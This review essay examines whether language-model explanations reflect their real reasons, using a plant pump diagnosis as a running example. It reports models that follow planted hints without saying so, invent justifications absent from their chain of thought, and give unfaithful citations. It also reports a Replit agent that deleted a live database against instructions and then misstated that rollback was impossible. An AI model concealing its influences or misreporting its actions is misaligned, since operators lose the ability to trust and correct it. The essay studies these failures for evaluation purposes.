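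Some explanations made predictions worse. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. In a moral dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 let four men die and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the sexes were reversed, it swerved, although the numbers were still equal. The normalised gain on such dilemmas was only 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on a diabetes dataset, so a plant cannot assume that the average gain applies to its own faults. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not be enough where safety requires a worst-case guarantee. They also leave open how to apply the measure to free text, the form most fault diagnoses take.

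### Plausible reasons and correct commands

An experiment in Xia's doctoral thesis, first reported in *Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents* (2024), gives some support to engineers who judge a system by whether its reasons make sense. Language-model agents controlled the modules of a small production system through its digital twin, a software copy that stays synchronized with the real equipment. In each of 100 situations, an agent read a log of recent events, wrote a short reason and then issued a command. Human raters scored each reason's plausibility from 1 to 5. In the table, exceptions are situations that the agent's standard procedures did not cover, such as a sensor failure.

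| Model, before extra training | Correct commands, all cases | Plausibility, all cases | Correct commands, exceptions | Plausibility, exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 4.7 | 41% | 4.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 4.3 | 50% | 3.8 |
| Qwen2 7B | 65% | 3.7 | 69% | 4.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 2.8 | 3% | 2.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 29% | 2.4 | 19% | 2.3 |

Over all cases, the models ranked in the same order on plausibility as on correctness. A manager could therefore have picked the best model by reading a sample of the reasons each one gave. Someone who reads Jacovi and Goldberg strictly might overlook this use of plausibility.

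However, the link is partly a result of the scoring method. Xia writes that a higher plausibility score reflects a correct command as well as a well-justified reason, so the raters did not judge the reasons separately. The evaluation also compared each reason with a reference reason for the correct command. When a conveyor got stuck, one agent reversed it and gave the reason "attempting reverse to clear potential jam". This reason scored 3, and the reference answer was to alert a supervisor. The agent's reason may still have accurately described why it reversed the conveyor.

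Plausibility was also a much poorer guide to correctness on the exceptions, where an operator would most want one. GPT-4o and Qwen2 7B both scored 4.0 out of 5 for plausibility, but GPT-4o was right in 41% of cases and Qwen2 7B in 69%. Even if the reasons for all of GPT-4o's correct commands had received full marks, the reasons for its wrong commands would still have averaged about 3.3.

Further training raised the scores of most models, and GPT-4o reached 100% correct commands and a plausibility score of 5.0. The training examples contained reference reasons alongside the correct commands, so the models learned to write the kind of reasons the raters wanted. Memorization probably also contributed to the perfect scores, because the researchers used the same dataset for training and testing.

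The experiment measured only correctness and plausibility, so its results are not direct evidence of faithfulness. A reason can accompany the right command without having led to it. The agents wrote the reason first, so it was part of the input when they chose the command and could have influenced the choice. A simple test would be to keep the event log the same, replace the agent's reason with a different one, and see whether the command changes. Another would be to delete the event that the reason cites and see whether the command changes.

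### Whether faithfulness can be measured at all

Researchers have proposed many other measures of faithfulness, which often contradict one another. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compares four explanations for a classifier's verdict on one sentence from a film review. LIME's explanation ranked last on sufficiency but first on a measure based on how many words must be removed before the verdict changes. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two measures of written explanations disagreed on 48% of cases in a set of common-sense questions, averaged over four models, which is close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

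If the measures are noisy readings of the same quantity, training a model to do better on one should improve the rest. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four measures that tamper with the chain of thought, for example by inserting a mistake or cutting it short. Training on one measure improved another in 96 of 144 comparisons, where chance would give about 72. A fifth measure erases the knowledge behind a reasoning step from the model and checks whether the answer changes. Training on it improved the other kinds more often, in 47 of 55 comparisons. However, it requires access to the model's weights, so customers of a closed model cannot use it.

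Disagreements between measures are hard to settle because there is no record of a model's true reasons to check against, so researchers have had to construct substitutes. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edited the facts available to a model so that they knew its reasons in advance. In one version Berlin is the capital of France, and in another London is. Both versions answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but an explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful only for the first. A good measure should rate the faithful explanation higher, but all seven that they tested often did no better than chance.

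One of the seven was a form of simulatability in which the observer predicts the answer to the original question. Both explanations point to "no", so the observer had little to distinguish them by. This result seems to count little against those of Mayne and colleagues, who used a version in which the observer predicts the answers to related questions. That version would distinguish the two explanations, because only one of them would lead an observer to expect a "yes" to "Is Berlin the capital of France?"

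Some measures appear to rate unfaithful explanations above faithful ones. Angdembay and colleagues examined a measure that removes the steps of a chain of thought one at a time. The more the answer's probability shifts, the more faithful the chain is rated. Against human labels, the measure scored 0.349 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so it tended to rate the unfaithful chains higher. A likely reason is that a model that has actually solved a problem can work out a missing step again, while a made-up justification no longer supports the answer without it. Unreliable human labels cannot fully explain the result, because the same reversal appeared when the researchers planted hints in the questions and so knew which answers depended on them. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a similar reversal for one of its own measures.

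Developers can also inflate faithfulness scores. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a method that detects when a test has removed part of the input and changes the model's output only then. On a task about medical trials, the method raised the combined score for comprehensiveness and sufficiency from −0.16 to 0.50 for explanations made of randomly chosen words, without changing the model's performance on the task. Buyers should therefore give little weight to a faithfulness score in a vendor's brochure unless they can repeat the test.

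These findings are strong evidence against relying on any single faithfulness score, but weaker evidence against measuring faithfulness at all. Jacovi and Goldberg expected every method to fail somewhere, because an explanation is simpler than the computation it describes and must leave something out. They recommended asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs. Some of the disagreement is also harmless, because whether a model needed a piece of evidence is a different question from whether that evidence was enough.

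The difficulty is mostly in grading a whole explanation. The engineer can check a narrower claim, such as "the agent would have named the bearing without the note", by removing the note and running the agent again. In the invented example, the probability that the agent names the bearing falls from 0.80 to 0.40, so the engineer can see that the claim is doubtful without a theory of faithfulness. Explanations that make such claims are easier to test than those that describe a train of thought.

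### Whether an explanation need only be actionable

Since faithfulness is so hard to establish, perhaps industry should ask for actionability instead. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose this criterion, which they define as an explanation's ability to help people make better-informed decisions and take effective action. They argue that self-explanations can be very plausible and highly actionable even when their faithfulness is questionable. People should read them as arguments to weigh, as a doctor might weigh the evidence for and against each diagnosis.

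Hitachi's fault-diagnosis agent shows why a plausible explanation can be attractive even if it isn't faithful. A maintenance worker learns from the agent's stated reason which valve to inspect and what to look for, and the repair is the same whether or not the model chose the valve for that reason.

*From Plausible to Actionable*, however, states that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and that actionability complements faithfulness without replacing it. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, takes a similar position and treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as separate qualities that each need their own evaluation. Herrewijnen and colleagues' proposal comes from an opinion paper and is untested. Only experiments on people can show whether actionable explanations improve their decisions.

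Herrewijnen and colleagues are arguably too pessimistic about self-explanations, which they doubt partly because they think a model has no access to the process that produces its output. Mayne and colleagues found a gain of 1.7 to 4.3 points for a model's own explanations over borrowed ones, which suggests that it has a little access. Herrewijnen and colleagues are arguably also too strict about faithfulness, because an unfaithful explanation can sometimes guide action safely. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random but meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights don't reflect how the system reached its answer, but users would soon learn to reject answers with highlighted punctuation and so make better decisions.

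Whether an explanation must be faithful therefore depends on what its reader will do with it. The operator of P-101 can act on "low suction pressure would cause the same vibration, so check the gauge" regardless of how the diagnosis agent reached its conclusion, because the gauge will show whether the pressure is low. Without a gauge, the operator has only the explanation to go on, and a false account of the basis for the diagnosis could lead to the wrong decision. The engineer who maintains the pipeline always needs a faithful explanation. If the explanation attributes the diagnosis to the spectrum when it came from the note, the engineer may spend a week improving the vibration data and leave the real fault untouched.

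## Whether models report their own reasons truthfully

A language model can write a reason for any decision with very little extra computation, so any explanation an operator gets will probably be a self-explanation. When the operator of P-101 asks why the system diagnosed bearing wear, the screen may show any of four texts. They differ in when they were written and which model wrote them, but all four read like an engineer's reasoning.

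### Four texts that pass for reasons

The wording in the last column is invented.

| Text | Who writes it, and when | What it might look like for P-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The deciding model, before its answer | "The shift note says probably the bearing again. The vibration doesn't rule that out. Go with bearing wear." |
| Summary of the chain of thought | A second model, from the first one's text | "Compared the vibration with likely faults and settled on bearing wear." |
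| Reasons in the answer | The deciding model, as part of its answer | "Bearing wear. The vibration is consistent with a worn bearing." |
| Explanation on request | Usually the same model, in a new call after the decision | "Vibration like this is a typical sign of a worn bearing." |

The other texts contain nothing false, but only the chain of thought mentions the shift note. The chain of thought is also normally the only text that could have affected the diagnosis, unless the agent has to state its reason before it acts, as in Xia's experiment.

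One model writes the summary of another model's text. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for the Claude models, describes this arrangement and says the summary keeps the key ideas. A passing remark about a shift note might not count as a key idea, so the summary could omit it.

When a user asks a model to explain an earlier answer, the model may no longer have access to the reasoning behind it. According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, those released before GPT-5.6 do not, by default, receive their reasoning from earlier turns when the user asks a further question. They have to infer their reasons from the visible conversation, much as an engineer reading it would. From GPT-5.6 onwards, models receive the earlier reasoning by default.

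Most customers of commercial models cannot read the chain of thought itself. Anthropic offers no setting that returns it, and OpenAI does not show it either. Both companies and Google offer summaries, but Google's Gemini models and Anthropic's newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, include them only if the customer asks. OpenAI's summaries can be unreliable. A post on its developer forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, reports that one summary setting began to return nothing.

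Anthropic and OpenAI send customers an encrypted copy of the reasoning so that the model can continue from it later. A plant could archive this copy, but its auditor could not read it. Asking for the reasoning directly may not work either, because some Claude models may refuse to put their internal reasoning in an answer. A "Why?" button would probably work better if it prompted the model for the evidence that supports the diagnosis.

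With downloadable models, however, users can read the whole chain of thought. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide to the company's open-weight models, recommends that software return it in full unless the customer excludes it. Most of the research below uses open-weight models for this reason.

### The planted-hint test

Since there is no record of a model's true reasons to compare these texts with, researchers plant one reason themselves:

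1. They ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion.
3. They keep the cases in which the answer switches to the one in the hint.
4. They check whether the model's text acknowledges the hint.

The score is the share of the kept cases in which the explanation mentions the added information. For P-101, the engineer would run the diagnosis agent without the shift note and then with it, keep the pairs in which the diagnosis changes to bearing wear, and check whether the explanation mentions the note. An explanation that discusses only vibration would fail, even if its engineering reasoning were sound.

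Random draws complicate the third step. In the invented figures used earlier, the agent names the bearing in 40% of runs without the note and 80% with it. Between paired runs without and with the note, the answer will therefore switch to the bearing 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.8). If the note had no effect, the figure would still be 24% (0.6 × 0.4). Half of the switches could therefore be due to chance, and in those cases a text that leaves out the note is not misleading. Turning off the random draws reduces the problem.

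### What the chain of thought leaves out

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced a test of whether a model's chain of thought mentions a hint that influenced its answer, and found that models followed hints they never mentioned. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied the test to reasoning models. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both models are now well out of date.

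*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, 300 from a broad set of academic subjects and 198 in graduate-level science. It answered every question first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, which made 41,832 runs across all the models. Five kinds of hint were written, and the sixth only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list. The written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate varied by model, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

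Size made little difference. GPT-OSS-120B had the second-highest score (84.9%) although it uses only about 5 billion parameters for each token, while two models with 32 billion scored 56.3% and 81.0%. Newer models did better than older ones in the DeepSeek and Qwen families, which is encouraging, but that is only two comparisons.

The differences between kinds of hint are probably more useful to a plant than the average:

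| Hint | Chains of thought that acknowledge it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The shift note on P-101 is a colleague's opinion, so it most resembles the professor's opinion. A pipeline that files its own diagnoses in the maintenance records and later retrieves them would give itself the hint at the top of the table. Young suggests that admitting to deference conflicts with what models learn about independent reasoning, whereas training encourages them to flag misconduct, but the study did not test this explanation.

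Models may report helpful hints even less often than harmful ones. Young cites a 2025 experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model reported 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If this holds for other models, an agent would rarely tell an operator that it had used a correct shift note, so the operator could not learn from its explanations how much it depends on such notes.

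### What gets from the chain of thought into the answer

In a companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the chain of thought and the answer separately for words connected with the hint. The 10,506 cases are nearly the same as before, plus those with reordered options.

| Where the hint appears | Cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | 5,820 (55.4%) |
| Both | 3,402 (32.4%) |
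| Neither | 1,236 (11.8%) |
| Answer only | 48 (0.5%) |

A reader would find the hint in about a third of the cases from the answers alone, and in 88% with the chain of thought as well. A plant that chooses a closed model loses access to the chain of thought, and Young did not test whether a vendor's summary would make up for that.

Much of the 55.4% comes from answers that gave no explanation, so it is not a rate of deception. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its 819 answers. The models that omitted the hint most often typically answered with a single letter, which is unsurprising because they were instructed to select exactly one option. An operator who reads only "bearing wear" has likewise received no explanation, rather than a false one.

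Some answers did contain false reasons. In one of the more than 60 cases that Young read closely, DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about diabetes and catheters. Its chain of thought included the point that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported a different option from the one in the hint. The model nevertheless gave the hinted option, and its answer included a reason that was absent from the chain of thought, namely that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, so fewer minerals build up on the catheter. A doctor might check the physiology and find it reasonable, without suspecting that the model had picked the option first. An agent that follows the shift note and then gives vibration as its reason fails in the same way.

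Young does not count how often this happened. The example came from one of the more forthcoming models, whose answers left out a hint present in the chain of thought in only 23.7% of cases. A longer explanation gives a model more chances both to disclose the hint and to make up a justification.

### How much weight the percentages can bear

Searching for keywords is crude. The list for the metadata hint includes "source", so a chain of thought about a heat source would count as an acknowledgement. For the professor hint, a remark that the person asking seems knowledgeable would not count, although it might well refer to the hint. Young points out that the search could miss paraphrases in both texts, so it is unclear whether a better method would widen or narrow the difference between them.

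The first study scored the same cases with two methods, and the results differed widely. The alternative method, which searched for typical phrases and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three language models, gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. For the professor's opinion, the phrase search gave 97.3% and the judge gave 53.9%. The phrase search accepted any mention of the professor, while the judge had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor's view. For example, "The professor says B, but I should check" counts under the phrase search but may not count under the judge.

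The published scores rank the models differently under the two methods, although Young writes that the ranking is stable. Qwen3.5-27B comes first by the phrase search and seventh by the judge, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think comes ninth by the phrase search and third by the judge. A plant using this table to choose a model could therefore pick a different one depending on the method.

Scores from separate studies are even harder to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' study and 74.8% in Young's, probably because Young used more explicit hints and a more lenient judge, and the hosted model may also have changed. The safest conclusion is that reasoning models often leave out a hint that changed their answer. Plant operators have to measure how often this happens in their own plant.

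Multiple-choice questions also differ greatly from plant work. The hint names one of four options, and the researchers put it directly into the question. A diagnosis agent writes free text, weighs several documents and sensor readings, and usually gets misleading information from a tool or another agent.

### Hints that arrive through a tool

The way a hint is presented affects how faithfully models report their reasoning. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, including the very large DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They gave the models questions on which people disagree, along with a cue about what the user would like to hear, such as that the user is a liberal or a conservative. The same cue appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. It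 was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, chat messages and personal notes, from which the model had to infer the preference.

Their criterion is stricter than Young's. The chain of thought must state a decision to fit the answer to the preference, and mentioning the preference is not enough. By this measure, all 15 models disclosed less when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, and they also disclosed less when it came as raw material. The difference in disclosure between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

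A low rate of disclosure does little harm if the model ignores the cue anyway. Gema and colleagues therefore also calculated how often a model follows the cue silently:

$$P(\text{follows silently}) = P(\text{follows}) \times \bigl(1 - P(\text{discloses} \mid \text{follows})\bigr)$$

This rate was also higher for tool results in every model, by 3 to 21 points. The OLMo models show why the correction is needed, because they disclosed very little about cues from tools but also seldom followed them.

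One remedy is to instruct the model to name the source of each relevant piece of information and say how it shaped the answer. With this instruction, the difference in how often models disclosed cues from the user's message and cues from tools shrank in seven models, grew in four and showed no clear change in the other four. In four of the seven, it shrank mainly because the models more often followed cues in the user's message without disclosing them, which is no improvement. GLM 5.2 and the two DeepSeek V4 models got better at disclosing cues from tools. The instruction is therefore worth trying, but engineers have to test it on the model they use.

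The retrieval agent supplies the shift note, so the note reaches the diagnosis agent by the worse of the two routes. But political and ethical preferences are not technical evidence. A model may have learned to adapt to its user's preferences without mentioning them, as a tactful person would, whereas a diagnosis agent is supposed to use maintenance notes, and there is no social reason for it to leave them out of its explanation. The percentages probably do not apply to plants, but the effect of the route could, because it appeared in every model even when the wording of the cue stayed the same.

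Outsiders cannot run the same test on the leading closed models because the test requires the raw chain of thought. They can still plant hints and examine the summaries and answers, which are what an operator would see.

### What an incomplete chain of thought is good for

Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that a chain of thought can be highly informative even if it is not strictly faithful. This seems right for an engineer investigating a wrong diagnosis. If the chain of thought mentions the shift note, the engineer knows what to remove in the next run, even if the text does not identify the note as decisive. Young's figures suggest that the chain of thought usually contains such a lead, at least when the hint is conspicuous.

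The planted hints may also make chains of thought look worse than they are. A model can use a hint that names the answer without writing anything down, because it has nothing to work out. To calculate the pressure at the pump's inlet from the tank level and the losses in each pipe, a model would probably have to write out the intermediate results, where a reader could find a mistake. This is consistent with earlier experiments from 2023, in which Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut chains of thought short and inserted errors into them, and found that the effect on the answer varied considerably from task to task.

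Routine monitoring is a less promising use. Gema and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the conversations and estimate whether each answer catered to the user's preference. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the chain of thought to the answer raised the score by at most 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message, and did not clearly raise it when the cue came from a tool. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker monitor, gained slightly more in both cases. The monitor was also less accurate in the conditions where models more often followed the cue silently, which is where monitoring would be most useful.

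The chain of thought is worth keeping, mainly for the engineer, who can investigate the shift note if it is mentioned there. The note may have caused the diagnosis even if the chain of thought doesn't mention it.

### Training models to explain themselves better

Models usually learn to reason from rewards for correct answers, which give them little incentive to disclose what influenced them. Young suspects that this is why models mention hints in the chain of thought but leave them out of the answer. If so, a different reward might lead models to mention the hints in their answers too.

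That reward must be chosen carefully, because the planted-hint test considers only cases in which the hint changed the answer, so a model could get full marks by mentioning every hint. Suppose the shift note changes the diagnosis in 100 cases and makes no difference in another 100. Agent A mentions the note in 80 cases of each kind. Agent B mentions it in 60 of the cases where it mattered and 10 of those where it didn't. Agent A scores higher on the planted-hint test, 80% to 60%, but whether it mentions the note is no guide to whether the note mattered.

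A correlation between influence and mention corrects for this. Let $a$ be the number of cases where the note mattered and the agent mentioned it, $b$ where it mattered and the agent did not mention it, $c$ where it did not matter but the agent mentioned it, and $d$ where neither was true. Then

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Agent A scores 0 and agent B about 0.52, where 1 would be perfect.

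Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a training method in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They took questions about everyday situations and simple inferences and inserted either a random word or someone's opinion, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is A. They compared the model's answers with and without the insertion to see whether it had mattered. The model then wrote explanations, and each one earned a reward if it mentioned an insertion that had mattered or left out one that had not. Training made explanations with above-average rewards more likely. It took about 60 hours per model on a single consumer graphics card.

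The scores below are correlations between influence and mention. The new tasks are question sets that the models did not see in training.

| Model and insertion | Before training | After training | After training, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, opinion | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3 8B, opinion | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.691 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random word | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.070 |
| Qwen3 8B, random word | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.093 |

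Before training, whether the models mentioned an opinion had almost nothing to do with whether it had swayed them, and training changed that substantially. Models therefore seem able to learn to explain themselves faithfully. The paper somewhat overstates its results when it calls the transfer to new tasks consistent, because only Qwen3 kept its full score, and only with opinions. Both models lost most of what they had learned about random words.

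Training on one kind of insertion barely improved results on the other. Llama made the only clear gain, from 0.048 to 0.178. A model that has learned to disclose a teacher's opinion may therefore still fail to disclose that it relied on a shift note, so a plant would need training examples made from its own documents. A plant that can train the model could produce these examples by removing one document at a time from past cases and rerunning the agent.

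Before training the models, Cheah and colleagues determined which insertions affected their decisions. They did not update these labels as training changed the models, so some may have gone out of date. Part of the increase in scores could then come from the models' decisions drifting towards the old labels rather than from better disclosure. Both models were also small, and their explanations became shorter, which leaves an operator with less context.

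One result from the same work helps to explain why honest self-explanation is difficult. Models can evidently learn to detect an influence on their decisions without learning to report it. The researchers also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models improved at this on the kinds of questions they had trained on, but still left the influence out when explaining a decision in prose.

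### A false account from an agent in use

When operators ask an agent what it did, its answer can also be wrong. In July 2025, Fortune reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted a live database, although Jason Lemkin, the software investor trying it out, had told it to make no changes. The agent then said that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data anyway. When he asked about the deletion, the agent said, among other things, that it had panicked when its queries came back empty.

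The statement about the rollback need not have been a lie. The agent may have had no information about the recovery function and produced a plausible sentence, as language models do. Either way, anyone who believed the statement would have given up on data that was still there. Similarly, if an agent in a plant reports that a valve is closed, the operator should check the valve's position indicator before acting on the report.

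Lemkin could disprove the claim about the rollback by recovering the data, but he had no comparable way to check the claim of panic. A person might explain such a mistake by saying they panicked, so a model trained on people's writing would be likely to produce that explanation whatever had happened.

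## Attribution to inputs, sources and internal features

Engineers can learn a good deal about a decision without asking the model for its reasons. They can change the model's input and record how the output changes. If they have the model's weights, they can also examine the numbers inside it.

### Dividing the influence between inputs

In the pump example, removing the shift note lowers the probability of a bearing-wear diagnosis from 0.80 to 0.40, removing the vibration spectrum lowers it to 0.70, and removing both lowers it to 0.20. The drop from removing both (0.60) is larger than the sum of the separate drops (0.50) because each item partly makes up for the loss of the other.

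Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the whole 0.60 between the two items. Imagine that the items reach the agent one at a time in a random order. Each item gets credit for the change in probability when it arrives, averaged over all possible orders. For item $i$ out of $n$ items, the value is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

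Here $N$ is the set of all items, and $v(S)$ is the probability of the output when the agent has only the items in $S$. The fraction is the chance that exactly those items arrive before item $i$. With two items there are only two orders:

| Order of arrival | Credit to the note | Credit to the spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Note first | 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 | 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10 |
| Spectrum first | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 |
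| Average | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The two values add up to 0.60, and three-quarters of that influence came from a colleague's remark. The other 0.20 is the probability that the agent would name the bearing from its instructions and the alert alone.

LIME, mentioned earlier in connection with film reviews, removes random combinations of items and fits a formula in which each item adds a fixed amount to the output. Runs that resemble the original input get more weight. If all four pump conditions get equal weight, LIME also gives 0.45 and 0.15, but its formula predicts 0.825 for the full input instead of the true 0.80. If a run with one item missing gets half the weight of the full input, and the run with both missing gets a quarter, the scores become 0.43 and 0.13. The scores therefore depend on a weighting that somebody has to choose. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025),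 a survey of explanation methods for language models, adds that LIME may give a score to an item that is absent, and that an item can become more important to the model without its score rising.

The weakness of Shapley values is the amount of computation they require. An exact calculation needs the model's output for every combination of items, and each added item doubles the number of combinations. Two documents need 4 runs, ten need 1,024 and twenty need more than a million. If a closed model does not expose its probabilities and each combination takes 100 runs, explaining one diagnosis based on ten documents would take 102,400 runs.

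### Making removal affordable

Engineers can reduce the computation by treating whole sentences, passages or documents as the items instead of single words, and by trying only a sample of the combinations. As a rule of thumb, *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses about ten runs per document, or about 100 for ten documents.

ContextCite goes further. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, describe the method in roughly these steps:

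1. Keep the model's answer as it is, and split the documents it received into sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of sentences, and calculate how probable the same answer would now be.
3. Repeat this with other random selections.
4. Fit a formula that adds up the effects of the sentences and pushes most of them to zero.

In one example, 32 runs were enough to estimate the effects of 98 sentences. This works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, so most effects are close to zero. The method also needs the probability of a given answer, which many closed models do not provide.

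Several later methods need even less computation. *AttriBoT* (2024) removes sentences in groups, reuses earlier calculations and uses a smaller model in place of the large one. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) estimates influence from the attention weights in less than half the time of a single run, but requires access to the model's internals. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove that the number of runs can depend on the error the user accepts rather than the length of the input. Halving the error slightly more than doubles the runs. The proof assumes that the model responds smoothly as parts of its input fade out, and the experiments used a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. This method also requires access to the model's internals.

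Attribution is harder to compute for agents. In the conversations that *Tokengeist* (2026) examines, ContextCite had a median of 77 sentences to score from 64 runs, so there were more unknowns than observations. An agent's log also keeps growing, which adds sentences to score. Shapley values suit the documents in one model call better than the agents in a pipeline. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, point out that most combinations of agents make no sense, since later agents cannot work without the output of earlier ones.

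### How removal can mislead

Overlapping documents, which are common in a plant, cause the most trouble. If somebody has copied the shift note into the maintenance log, removing either version alone does not change the output, so both score zero. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) reports this failure for duplicated sentences and recommends Shapley values, which are less prone to it. In the pump example, the Shapley values would be 0.23 for each version of the note and 0.13 for the spectrum.

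Shapley values only partly solve this problem. With five versions of the note, each version gets about 0.10 and the spectrum gets 0.12, so the spectrum ranks first even though the notes together account for 0.48. An engineer should therefore group documents that repeat each other and remove them together.

Deletions can also produce an input the agent would never receive in use. If an agent normally receives the suction pressure, it may treat a missing value as a sign of a broken sensor and change its diagnosis for that reason. Replacing the reading with a normal one is a better test of whether its value mattered. Sun warns that deletions can remove useful context along with the item under test. In the same thesis, Sun found that highlighted words can score well on faithfulness and still be a poor guide to whether the model used the documents it received.

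Input attribution shows the operator what a diagnosis is based on. If a shift note ranks highest, the operator has good reason to look further. But attribution covers only the inputs the agent received. The suction pressure never reached the diagnosis agent, so even accurate scores could not show that it was missing.

### Citations

Many assistants mark each statement with the document it supposedly came from. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that support a statement from sources that caused the model to write it. For example, the diagnosis agent might cite a manual that says worn bearings make pumps vibrate, which supports the statement, even though the shift note caused the diagnosis.

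Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and influenced it. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from its training and then cite a retrieved document that agrees. The citation looks the same as it would if the model had taken the answer from the document. They estimated that up to 57% of the citations in their experiment were unfaithful in this way.

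*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the experiment with better controls on an open 7-billion-parameter model. The model answered questions from five passages and cited one passage for each sentence of its answer. The researchers then copied four words from a sentence into a passage the model had not cited for it, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon.

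| Question set | Sentences whose citation moved |
|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 52 of 371 (14.0%) |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 29 of 319 (9.1%) |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 64 of 433 (14.8%) |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 25 of 864 (2.9%) |

The four added words caused the citation to move. It is less certain that every move shows an unfaithful citation. Khan and Bhuyan concede that the altered passage does contain the words of the answer, so a model instructed to cite the passages might reasonably choose it. The test can also miss unfaithful citations, because a citation that stays in place may still belong to a document the model did not need. The percentages show how easily matching words cause a model to cite a passage, but they differ between the question sets, so a plant could not apply them to its own manuals.

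Rewarding correct answers did not clearly improve citation in any of the three search agents that Khan and Bhuyan tested, all built by other researchers from the same model. One agent became slightly worse at citing. An improvement of about 7 percentage points would probably have shown up in the tests.

A second recent experiment measured influence more directly, by removing the source. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 leading models trivia questions with a user's suggested answer, and told them to end with a line naming any information they had relied on. A suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present, but in at most one of four runs without it. Nine of the models each named only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5.5 named 55% of them, but also 23% of the suggestions that had made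 no difference. For GPT-5 mini the figures were 71% and 65%, so users could learn very little from its closing line.

Zhou and colleagues also trained four small open models on examples labelled by their own removal tests. The models' attribution lines were then right in 85% to 90% of cases, averaged across suggestions that influenced the answer and those that did not, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on user suggestions alone made one model worse at crediting tool output, so a plant would have to train on every kind of source its agents use. Messages from other agents, such as the one the planning agent for P-101 depends on, may need particular care. When two sources disagreed and the answer depended on the one from another AI, two of the trained models credited that source in only 8% to 9% of cases.

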